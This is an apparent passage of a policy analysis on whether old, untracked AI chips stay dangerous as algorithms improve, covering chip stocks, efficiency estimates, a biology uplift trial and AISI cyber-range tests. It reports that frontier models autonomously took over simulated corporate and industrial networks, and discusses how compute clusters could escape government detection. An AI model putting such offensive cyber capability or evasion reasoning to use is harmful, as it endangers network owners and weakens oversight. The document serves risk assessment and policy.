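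This has already happened to earlier generations. In Epoch AI's series for Nvidia chips, the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87 per cent of the total in late 2022 to 21 per cent two years later, even though its combined speed rose slightly, from 7.4 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The generation before it, Volta, fell from 96 per cent of Nvidia's total in early 2020 to 2 per cent in late 2024, while its computing power grew by about a quarter.

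### Wear, prices and electricity

Some old chips fail and drop out of the stock. Meta reported in 2024 that while it was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and faulty GPU memory caused 220 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3 per cent of the chips in that time, or about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, three quarters of the chips would still work after three years and 62 per cent after five. Actual losses are probably smaller at first, since technicians can fix many faults with a restart or a repair. Losses could grow as the chips age, and the oldest H100s are only about four years old.

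Epoch AI assumes a typical chip lifespan of three to six years in its estimates. Companies use similar periods in their accounts. From 2025 Meta wrote off its servers over five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly. These periods are forecasts of how long equipment will be worth using, and a chip with no value in the accounts may still run well.

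Even the 9 per cent rate makes little difference to either side of the argument. It would reduce the Hopper share after three years from 2.2 to about 1.6 per cent, so nearly all of the fall comes from the addition of new chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in one of the last section's cases, the effective compute of the shrinking stock still grows 2.7-fold a year. A hard limit on lifespan would matter much more. If every chip failed by the age of six years, all the Hopper chips sold by October 2025 would be out of use by late 2031 and would no longer pose any danger.

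Prices give owners little reason to discard old chips. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of a new H100 or H200 fell only about 17 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although Blackwell chips were on sale by then. Sales of the two chips even rose in the quarter after Nvidia called the move to Blackwell nearly complete. Rental prices across the industry then rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, according to Epoch AI, as AI companies competed for scarce capacity. Used chips are unlikely to become very cheap in such a market. If supply ever overtakes demand, though, the new chips that shrink the old stock's share would also make old chips cheaper.

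The cost of electricity is often a better reason than wear to retire a chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, so each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 11 cents an hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, or roughly $2 an hour per H100-equivalent. Rents would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before they no longer covered an H100's electricity.

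The owner of a data centre with a limited power supply can triple its output by replacing working A100s with Google's TPU v6e, from 2024. According to the chip data behind Epoch AI's growth estimate, an A100 draws 400 watts and provides about 0.32 of an H100-equivalent, while a TPU v6e draws 380 watts and provides 0.93. A 100-megawatt site could hold A100s worth about 39,000 H100-equivalents or TPUs worth about 122,000.

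Someone who can't buy new chips doesn't have that choice. Running 1,000 H100s for 90 days uses about $240,000 of electricity at the same price, while the chips cost about $25 million new. Power costs therefore push old chips out of the best data centres, but don't necessarily stop people from using them elsewhere.

### Where old chips go

Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how quickly a leading cluster can pass to another user. Elon Musk's company xAI opened it in 2024, and it soon had more computing power than any other single site. By May 2026, xAI was expanding its larger Colossus 2 and had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

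Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and other systems, such as those choosing advertisements and posts on social media. Older chips can do much of this work.

Less is known about who owns the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. It has no full breakdown of the other owners and does not model chips smuggled into China. Maps of data centres are also incomplete. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That is still much more than the 10 to 20 per cent that *Trends in AI Supercomputers*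 (2025) estimated its dataset captured a year earlier.

The ownership figures show how shares can mislead. Everyone outside the five big companies held 37 per cent of the stock in early 2024 and 29 per cent at the end of 2025, but their computing power grew more than sixfold over that period. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to a stock of roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2024, so these owners went from about 0.9 million to 5.8 million.

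### From a small share to a small risk

A falling share does matter to an organisation trying to keep up with the leaders. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A rival that matched it in 2023 and bought nothing afterwards would have had 6 per cent of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025, and could hardly have competed to build the best model. But the rival would still have had as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, and could have done anything dangerous that this amount allowed.

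World totals are also a poor guide to what one group can do, because chips with different owners can't easily work on the same training run. A better measure is the largest cluster that a single actor can assemble. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 set the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. On this trend, the record would pass a million two years later, and a cluster the size of the original Colossus 1 would be less than a tenth as large as the record holder.

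Building that copy would take only 2.5 per cent of the Hopper chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. So the Hopper generation could fall to 2 per cent of the world's stock and still contain enough chips for 40 clusters of this size.

Assembling such a cluster in secret would be much harder than it looks from the arithmetic. The chips would need about 140 megawatts of power, fast connections between them and a very large building, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres of this size easily. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per chip in leading clusters improved 1.6-fold a year, so an owner of three-year-old chips needs about four times as many to equal a new cluster. The extra chips need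 more space and power, which makes the cluster easier to detect. For harms that need a very large cluster, the relative argument's conclusion is therefore roughly right, but much of the reason is that such clusters are hard to hide.

A smaller cluster, such as the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example, needs only about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes. If only 1 per cent of the 4 million Hopper chips belong to owners whom no government can identify, those 40,000 chips are enough for 40 such clusters. They were 0.2 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and would be about 0.01 per cent three years later. But if better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for some harmful capability by two thirds each year, the same chips would be enough for 120 clusters after one year and 360 after two. The 1 per cent is only an illustration. Whatever the true share,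 if a fixed capability is enough to do harm, the useful figure is the number of unaccounted-for chips divided by the number each group needs.

### What a delay adds

All of these projections treat the old stock as fixed, but it will keep growing until tracking begins. The table shows how large the untracked stock would be, in millions of H100-equivalents, if a worldwide tracking requirement for all new chips began at the end of each year. The figures include every chip sold by that date, even those already retired.

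| Tracking begins at the end of | If yearly additions keep growing 2.5× | If the stock grows 2.3× a year | If yearly additions stay at 33 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 46 | 53 |
| 2027 | 137 | 106 | 87 |
| 2028 | 345 | 243 | 120 |

On the current trend, a one-year delay makes the legacy stock about 2.6 times as large, and a two-year delay makes it 6.5 times as large. Whenever the stock more than doubles in a year, as it does in the first two cases, a one-year delay adds more untracked computing power than the industry had sold until then. The damage is modest only if purchases level off, in which case the stock becomes 1.6 times as large after one year and 2.3 times as large after two.

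Delaying tracking looks much less serious when risk is judged by the untracked chips' share of the stock. All existing chips are untracked on the day tracking begins, regardless of the year. If the stock then grows 2.6-fold a year, the legacy share falls to about 6 per cent after three years. Starting a year late only means reaching 6 per cent a year late. But when risk is judged by fixed capabilities, the chips added during the delay remain a problem for as long as they work. They are also newer and faster than the earlier ones, so a group needs fewer of them to reach a given capability.

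Waiting does less harm because most of the additional chips will go to large companies that governments can easily question, and because willing owners could enrol their chips later using Nvidia's location software, which already runs on Hopper and newer chips.

The relative argument also depends on a rule that covers all new chips, but the Chip Security Act would cover only those that are exported or change hands abroad. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that pattern continued and American owners faced no similar requirement, the untracked share of the world's stock would level off at around 72 per cent instead of shrinking towards zero. American authorities can inspect chips on their own territory, but they would first need to know where the chips are.

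## Measurements of efficiency: how much more the same chips can do

The worked examples so far assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples or rises sixfold every year. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. After three years, 1,000 H100s would be equivalent to about 4,000 at the lowest rate and 216 million at the highest. Researchers have measured different things, and only some of their measurements apply to a group whose chips never change.

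### Fits across many models

One method is to take published results from many models, estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from extra computing, and count the rest as algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of next-word prediction. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, which forecasters usually round to three. The 95 per cent interval corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

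The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its method also has difficulty separating the effects of better algorithms from those of more chips, because developers with the newest algorithms tended to have the most chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this could shrink the total gain about tenfold, which would lower the yearly rate to a factor of about two.

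Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked instead at what finished models can do. A single benchmark can't compare models released years apart, because new models soon score close to 100 per cent. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on it and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

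C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in size but not in method, and only three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The b of leading models rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency gain at sixfold a year.

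That figure is only as reliable as the estimate of k. The first two Llama generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

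The most useful result for legacy compute is that capability rises by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) even when training compute stays constant, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. A developer limited to GPT-4's training compute would take about three and a half years to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's, though the range implies anywhere from two to ten years. The rest of the frontier's gain, about 0.25 units a year, is close to the 0.27 expected from fivefold annual growth in training compute with k at 0.168. On these figures, roughly half of the progress at the frontier comes from methods that would also work on old chips.

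### Catching up with a level someone else has reached

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it finds the smallest training run that had reached the score by each date and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted toward the scores the author trusted most was close to 60-fold.

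The individual results vary widely. The least compute used to reach a score of 50 fell about twofold a year, but only two models set that record. For a score of 45, it fell almost 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach 45, in February 2025, with a huge amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, a difference too large to come from a week of better algorithms. Many of the records also cover less than a year, so their yearly rates are extrapolations.

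Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two unusually wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were responsible for the result. When the author removed them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong. He also objected that newer developers are more likely to train for the tests, that test questions leak into training data over time, and that newer models reason at length before answering, which uses compute that the training total doesn't include. These objections are harder to answer. Shah nevertheless agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up.

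The author's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. As a test, he and Shah each forecast how much less compute it would take by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released a year earlier. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author forecast a 20-fold reduction and Shah about 13-fold, a smaller gap than their argument would suggest.

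Like DeepSeek-V3 in the earlier example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp could be trained on 1,000 H100s. Its training used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored 65.9 on the index. GPT-4 had scored 21.5 with about five times the training compute.

### Testing improvements one at a time

Both methods rely on models that companies built for their own purposes. An ablation experiment gives researchers more control, because they train the same model with and without a particular improvement and compare how much compute each version needs.

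Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on small models, covering the main improvements in design and training since 2017 and the earlier switch to the transformer. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so some of them overlap. Even after adding estimates by other researchers for methods not covered in the experiments, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

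Gundlach and colleagues think the missing gains appear only in larger training runs. They trained transformers alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. If this trend continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, the transformer needs 352 times less. A second advance also saves more compute at larger scale. Developers learned in 2022 that they had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting this reduces the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. The extrapolation gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two advances account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold,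 or about 1.3-fold a year.

The extrapolation is long because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend would change the totals a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also stopped at methods from 2023 and didn't test different datasets. But a University of Chicago team reached a similar view of where the large gains come from, finding in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

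The age of a chip doesn't determine the size of a training run. One server with eight H100s, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, performs 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is almost twice the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 3,360-fold gain, and 1,000 H100s would perform over 100 times as much as the single server. So a group with even a modest number of H100s could use nearly all of the methods that made the models of 2023 efficient.

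Future advances may not help the 1,000 H100s. If the next one saves compute only in runs above 10^26 FLOP, only frontier developers will benefit. Efficiency estimates can hide this problem. Gundlach and colleagues show that if developers kept using the same modern design in ever larger runs, their efficiency compared with an LSTM would appear to grow 63 per cent a year, even without any new invention. A group with a fixed number of chips would gain nothing from that growth, because it comes entirely from using more compute.

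Data is the other large source of gains. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that paired publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, a run that a single H100 could finish in about seven hours, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest data and design gave an efficiency gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

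Patel and Han expected their figure to be lower than 3-fold, because their runs were too small for many improvements to matter and their tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, since large models have room to learn from poor text as well. If so, better data would partly offset the advantage that other advances give large runs. The improved datasets are public, so owners of old chips can use them too. But most are better selections from the same archive of web pages, so the gains from further selection are limited.

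### The same eight chips, year after year

An online contest measures progress on fixed hardware. Contestants use one server with eight H100s to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. The fastest run to reach a set level of accuracy at predicting web text holds the record. The chips and the target stay the same, so the record improves only when someone finds a better method or gets more work out of the chips.

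The starting version of the NanoGPT speedrun took 45 minutes in 2024. By January 2025 contestants needed 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) puts the record at 1 minute 21.2 seconds in May 2026.

That is a 33-fold improvement in two years, or 5.8-fold a year. Most of that gain, a factor of 15, came by January 2025, while contestants were still making the first improvements to the starting program. A group that already uses good methods can't repeat that early gain. Since January 2025 the record has improved 2.2-fold, or about 1.8-fold a year. Even small improvements now take a lot of work. The three Yale students who set the May record tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made things worse, and the one that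 worked saved 0.6 seconds.

A contest over one small model is a narrow test, and some of its tricks may not work elsewhere. But unlike the other estimates, it includes the gains from software that keeps chips busier. Such software lets the owner of old chips finish a training run sooner, even though it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

The full-sized GPT-2 has a similar record. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts the original training cost at about $43,000, for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. In January 2026 Karpathy could train a slightly better model in about three hours on eight H100s for $73. He calculates that the cost fell 2.5-fold every year, but much of that fall is due to better chips. Google rated the TPU v3 at about 123 trillion FLOP/s, so the computation needed, measured by the chips' peak capacity, fell roughly 27-fold over seven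 years, or 1.6-fold a year. Five weeks later a contributor cut the time on the same eight chips from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by changing the training data.

### Why the rates differ

| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Includes training after pre-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | No |
| Speed record on eight H100s | January 2025 – May 2026 | 1.8-fold | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | No |
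| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | No |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | 6-fold | Yes |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Yes |

All the estimates below threefold leave out what developers do after pre-training. Since late 2024 this has included a great deal of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from the resulting reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A tenfold gain over two years is about 3.2-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 2.8-fold yearly gain from pre-training gives about ninefold a year, which is between the two highest estimates.

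We should not expect such a gain every year. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to solve some problems. Before that, they succeeded so rarely that there was little to reward. This was a single step, and the next one might come in one year or in ten.

Copying an improvement also takes less computing than finding it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents spent two weeks looking for better settings on another version of the speed contest. They used about 14,000 chip-hours on some 10,000 training runs and cut the number of training steps by 2 per cent, from 2,990 to 2,930. Anyone who copies the winning settings needs only one run. A group with old chips can therefore benefit from searches it could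 never have carried out itself, provided that somebody publishes the results.

Followers can even learn from the leader's model through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger one's output. In 2025, Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because the compute that went into the stronger model doesn't appear in the smaller one's total. MIRI's author included them, reasoning that followers will normally have stronger models to learn from. MIRI's approach is more realistic for judging what old chips can do, but it makes the result depend on access to stronger models. Developers who publish little about their methods can also restrict who uses their best models.

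### Models that someone else trained

Training efficiency matters less to a group that downloads its models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months, although the lag on a particular skill, such as hacking, may differ. In the worked example, a group that trained its own models on 1,000 H100s fell between one and five years behind the frontier. If it downloaded open-weight models instead, it could be about four months behind without using any training compute.

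Old chips can therefore become much more capable in a single day. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and, according to NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72*, near-frontier capabilities. Anyone with enough memory to hold the model gained those capabilities that day, regardless of what models they had trained themselves.

This makes the absolute level hard to forecast from efficiency trends, because it depends on whether a handful of companies, several of them Chinese, keep releasing their best models for free. If they stopped, the owners of old chips would keep every model they had already downloaded but would have to get further improvements from their own training. A government worried about a fixed capability can therefore learn more from watching releases than from estimating k. Once a model with that capability is public,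 a threshold in training compute is almost no help in determining who can use it.

Better methods also make it cheaper to run a model of a given quality. *Price of Progress*, another study by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold drop a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. At the threefold rate, an old server that could handle 1,000 tasks a day at a fixed standard could handle 3,000 a day one year later.

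### What old hardware still can't do

Memory is the most immediate limit on running downloaded models. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.8-Max take up 2.4 terabytes. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 30 of them, and the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Five servers with eight H100s each would be a realistic minimum. A group with only one of these servers can't run the model at that precision, though it could run many of the strong open-weight models of earlier years. It would have to choose a smaller model, such as one with 27 billion parameters, which fits easily on one H100. Willison has written about running a model of that size on a laptop.

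Spreading a model over several servers creates another difficulty, because the chips have to exchange data for every word they produce. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second with other chips in the same server, but a typical network connection between servers carries only about 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. Training puts an even heavier load on these links. The 1,000 H100s in the worked example can finish their 90-day run only if they are in one place with a suitable network. Someone who bought the same chips in small lots from a dozen resellers might have enough arithmetic capacity for the run but still be unable to carry it out.

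Older chips also benefit less from speedups that rely on shorter number formats. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, which the H100 introduced, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode, which came with Blackwell. Each time developers learn to use a shorter format without losing accuracy, the newest chips can run roughly twice as fast, while older ones gain less or nothing. Part of the progress in the speed contest came from 8-bit arithmetic, so a group with A100s could not have fully matched it, and the estimates in the table are somewhat too high for those chips.

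The heaviest burden may be the computing that new models use when they answer. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of reasoning models rises by roughly the same amount each time the length of their reasoning is multiplied by a given factor, so each equal gain takes several times more computing than the last. MIRI's author compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one used a tenth of the training compute and performed better, but it cost more to run because it wrote much more before answering. Some of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore offset by greater use of compute at inference.

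How much this matters depends on the task. The author argues that inference is rarely an obstacle to catastrophic misuse, since a criminal who needs a model to succeed only once or twice can wait a long time and pay a large bill. Shah replies that the costs do matter for the most valuable tasks models can do today. They can both be right. If one copy of Qwen3.8-Max occupies 40 H100s, the 1,000 H100s can run 25 copies at a time, which is plenty for a small team with one project but very little for anyone hoping to match a company like OpenAI, whose 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could run over 40,000 copies.

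### A range for fixed chips

For a group that trains its own models on a fixed number of chips, an efficiency gain of two- to sixfold a year is defensible, with threefold as a working figure. The controlled experiments and the recent speed records point to rates just below twofold a year, but they leave out reinforcement learning, and the experiments used very small models, so the true figure is probably higher. The sixfold estimate includes the arrival of reasoning models, which was probably a one-off, and would be nearer to four- or fivefold without the doubtful Llama 3.1 result. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI gives a higher estimate of several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

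Faster rates are plausible for a group that copies a capability others have already demonstrated, especially if it can learn from their models. Shah's forecast of 13-fold is reasonable for a single year. Extending it much beyond that would be risky, because it depends on other people's models staying available and includes longer reasoning as an efficiency gain.

Even the narrower range of rates leads to very different chip counts within a few years. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 1,000 H100s today. Three years from now it would take 125 if efficiency doubles every year, 37 if it triples, and five if it rises sixfold.

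## Catastrophic misuse: evidence from capability tests and trials

Misuse looks like the clearest case for an absolute threshold. A pathogen will spread even if a company elsewhere has a much better model, and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) either works on a given machine or fails.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner similarly distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets", and puts both bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure in the second group. The cost of a fixed capability keeps falling, so she compares the problem to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors there would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

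A threshold is useful only if someone can locate it. For misuse, that means measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with using the tools they already had, such as a search engine.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a real biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus not known to cause disease as a stand-in. A random half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google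 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

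So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference, but it probably didn't triple the chance of success. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

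Judging by the logs, AI may not have helped more partly because the models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, although they gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Still, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so AI seems to have helped people get started.

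These results suggest that better models improve a novice's chances gradually, which can still matter if enough people try. That doesn't fit the simplest version of the absolute argument, in which nobody can do harm until a model passes some level and then anybody can. Five people completed the core tasks without AI. For the three core tasks together, the pooled statistical model estimates that AI raised the chance of success by a factor of about 1.3. Under the trial's conditions, 66 of 1,000 novices would succeed without AI and 87 with it. Far fewer would succeed on their own, with or without AI, because the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and didn't require them to obtain the materials or join the separate tasks into one project.

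The trial comes close to directly measuring how much AI could help owners of old chips. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months in general ability, so by about the end of 2025 anyone should have been able to download models roughly as good as those in the trial and run them without an outside classifier blocking requests. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. People may get better at using AI, and newer models built for biology make fewer mistakes with sequences and protocols. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

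### Written tests and developers' own thresholds

Results from written tests are more alarming. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on biology and chemistry questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry, and frontier models have far surpassed them in biology. According to AISI, models also outperform such experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed.

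A government that set its threshold at "better than an expert on a biology test" would have concluded that models had crossed it before Hong and colleagues' trial began. Yet models that beat experts on such tests gave novices modest help at most. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. If that is right, a trained biologist can do more harm with the same model than a beginner, and a single threshold will be too high for one or too low for the other.

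Developers have tried to write thresholds that describe the harm itself. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers help with known weapons, and Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached it. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not reached CB-2, but said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help. In an early 2025 document that Toner quotes, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

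Because these thresholds describe a capability, better algorithms don't make them outdated, as they do a threshold in FLOP. Their weakness is that each company judges its own models, partly with tests like AISI's. The laboratory trial suggests that developers were right in 2025 to describe their models as "close" to the thresholds rather than "there". Another weakness is that the thresholds bind only the companies that adopt them. If a developer with no such policy releases a model's weights, the owner of an old server can run the model without anyone having assessed whether it crosses the CB-1 threshold.

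They also do little about specialised biological models. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but make an exception for tools like AlphaFold, which are small enough to train on a single old chip. These tools don't do the laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues' participants found very hard, so the danger from specialised models probably comes mainly from people who already have scientific training.

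### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Tests of hacking ability resemble real attacks more closely, because the entire attack takes place on computers. AISI uses narrow tasks that each test one skill, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

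In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level narrow tasks. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview also took over the whole simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version tested in May did so in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains are not limited to one developer's models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models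 in UK cyber evaluation*.

The increase from 3 to 6 successes would matter little to an attacker who could keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success each time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But real networks often have people and software watching for intruders, and a failed attempt may alert them. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The best models of spring 2026 could take over a network that nobody was defending, but AISI says that its tests don't show how the models would perform against a company's defended systems. The level of capability needed against good defences is still unknown.

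Models are quickly approaching that level. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

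### Open-weight models on the same tests

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of those two models private, so the owner of old chips could run them only by stealing the weights. For most groups, the best open-weight model is a better guide to what they could do with old chips. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. On the narrow tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it, but it did worse than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

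AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It has less confidence in the figure from cyber ranges, because it has only a few of them. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means frontier models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

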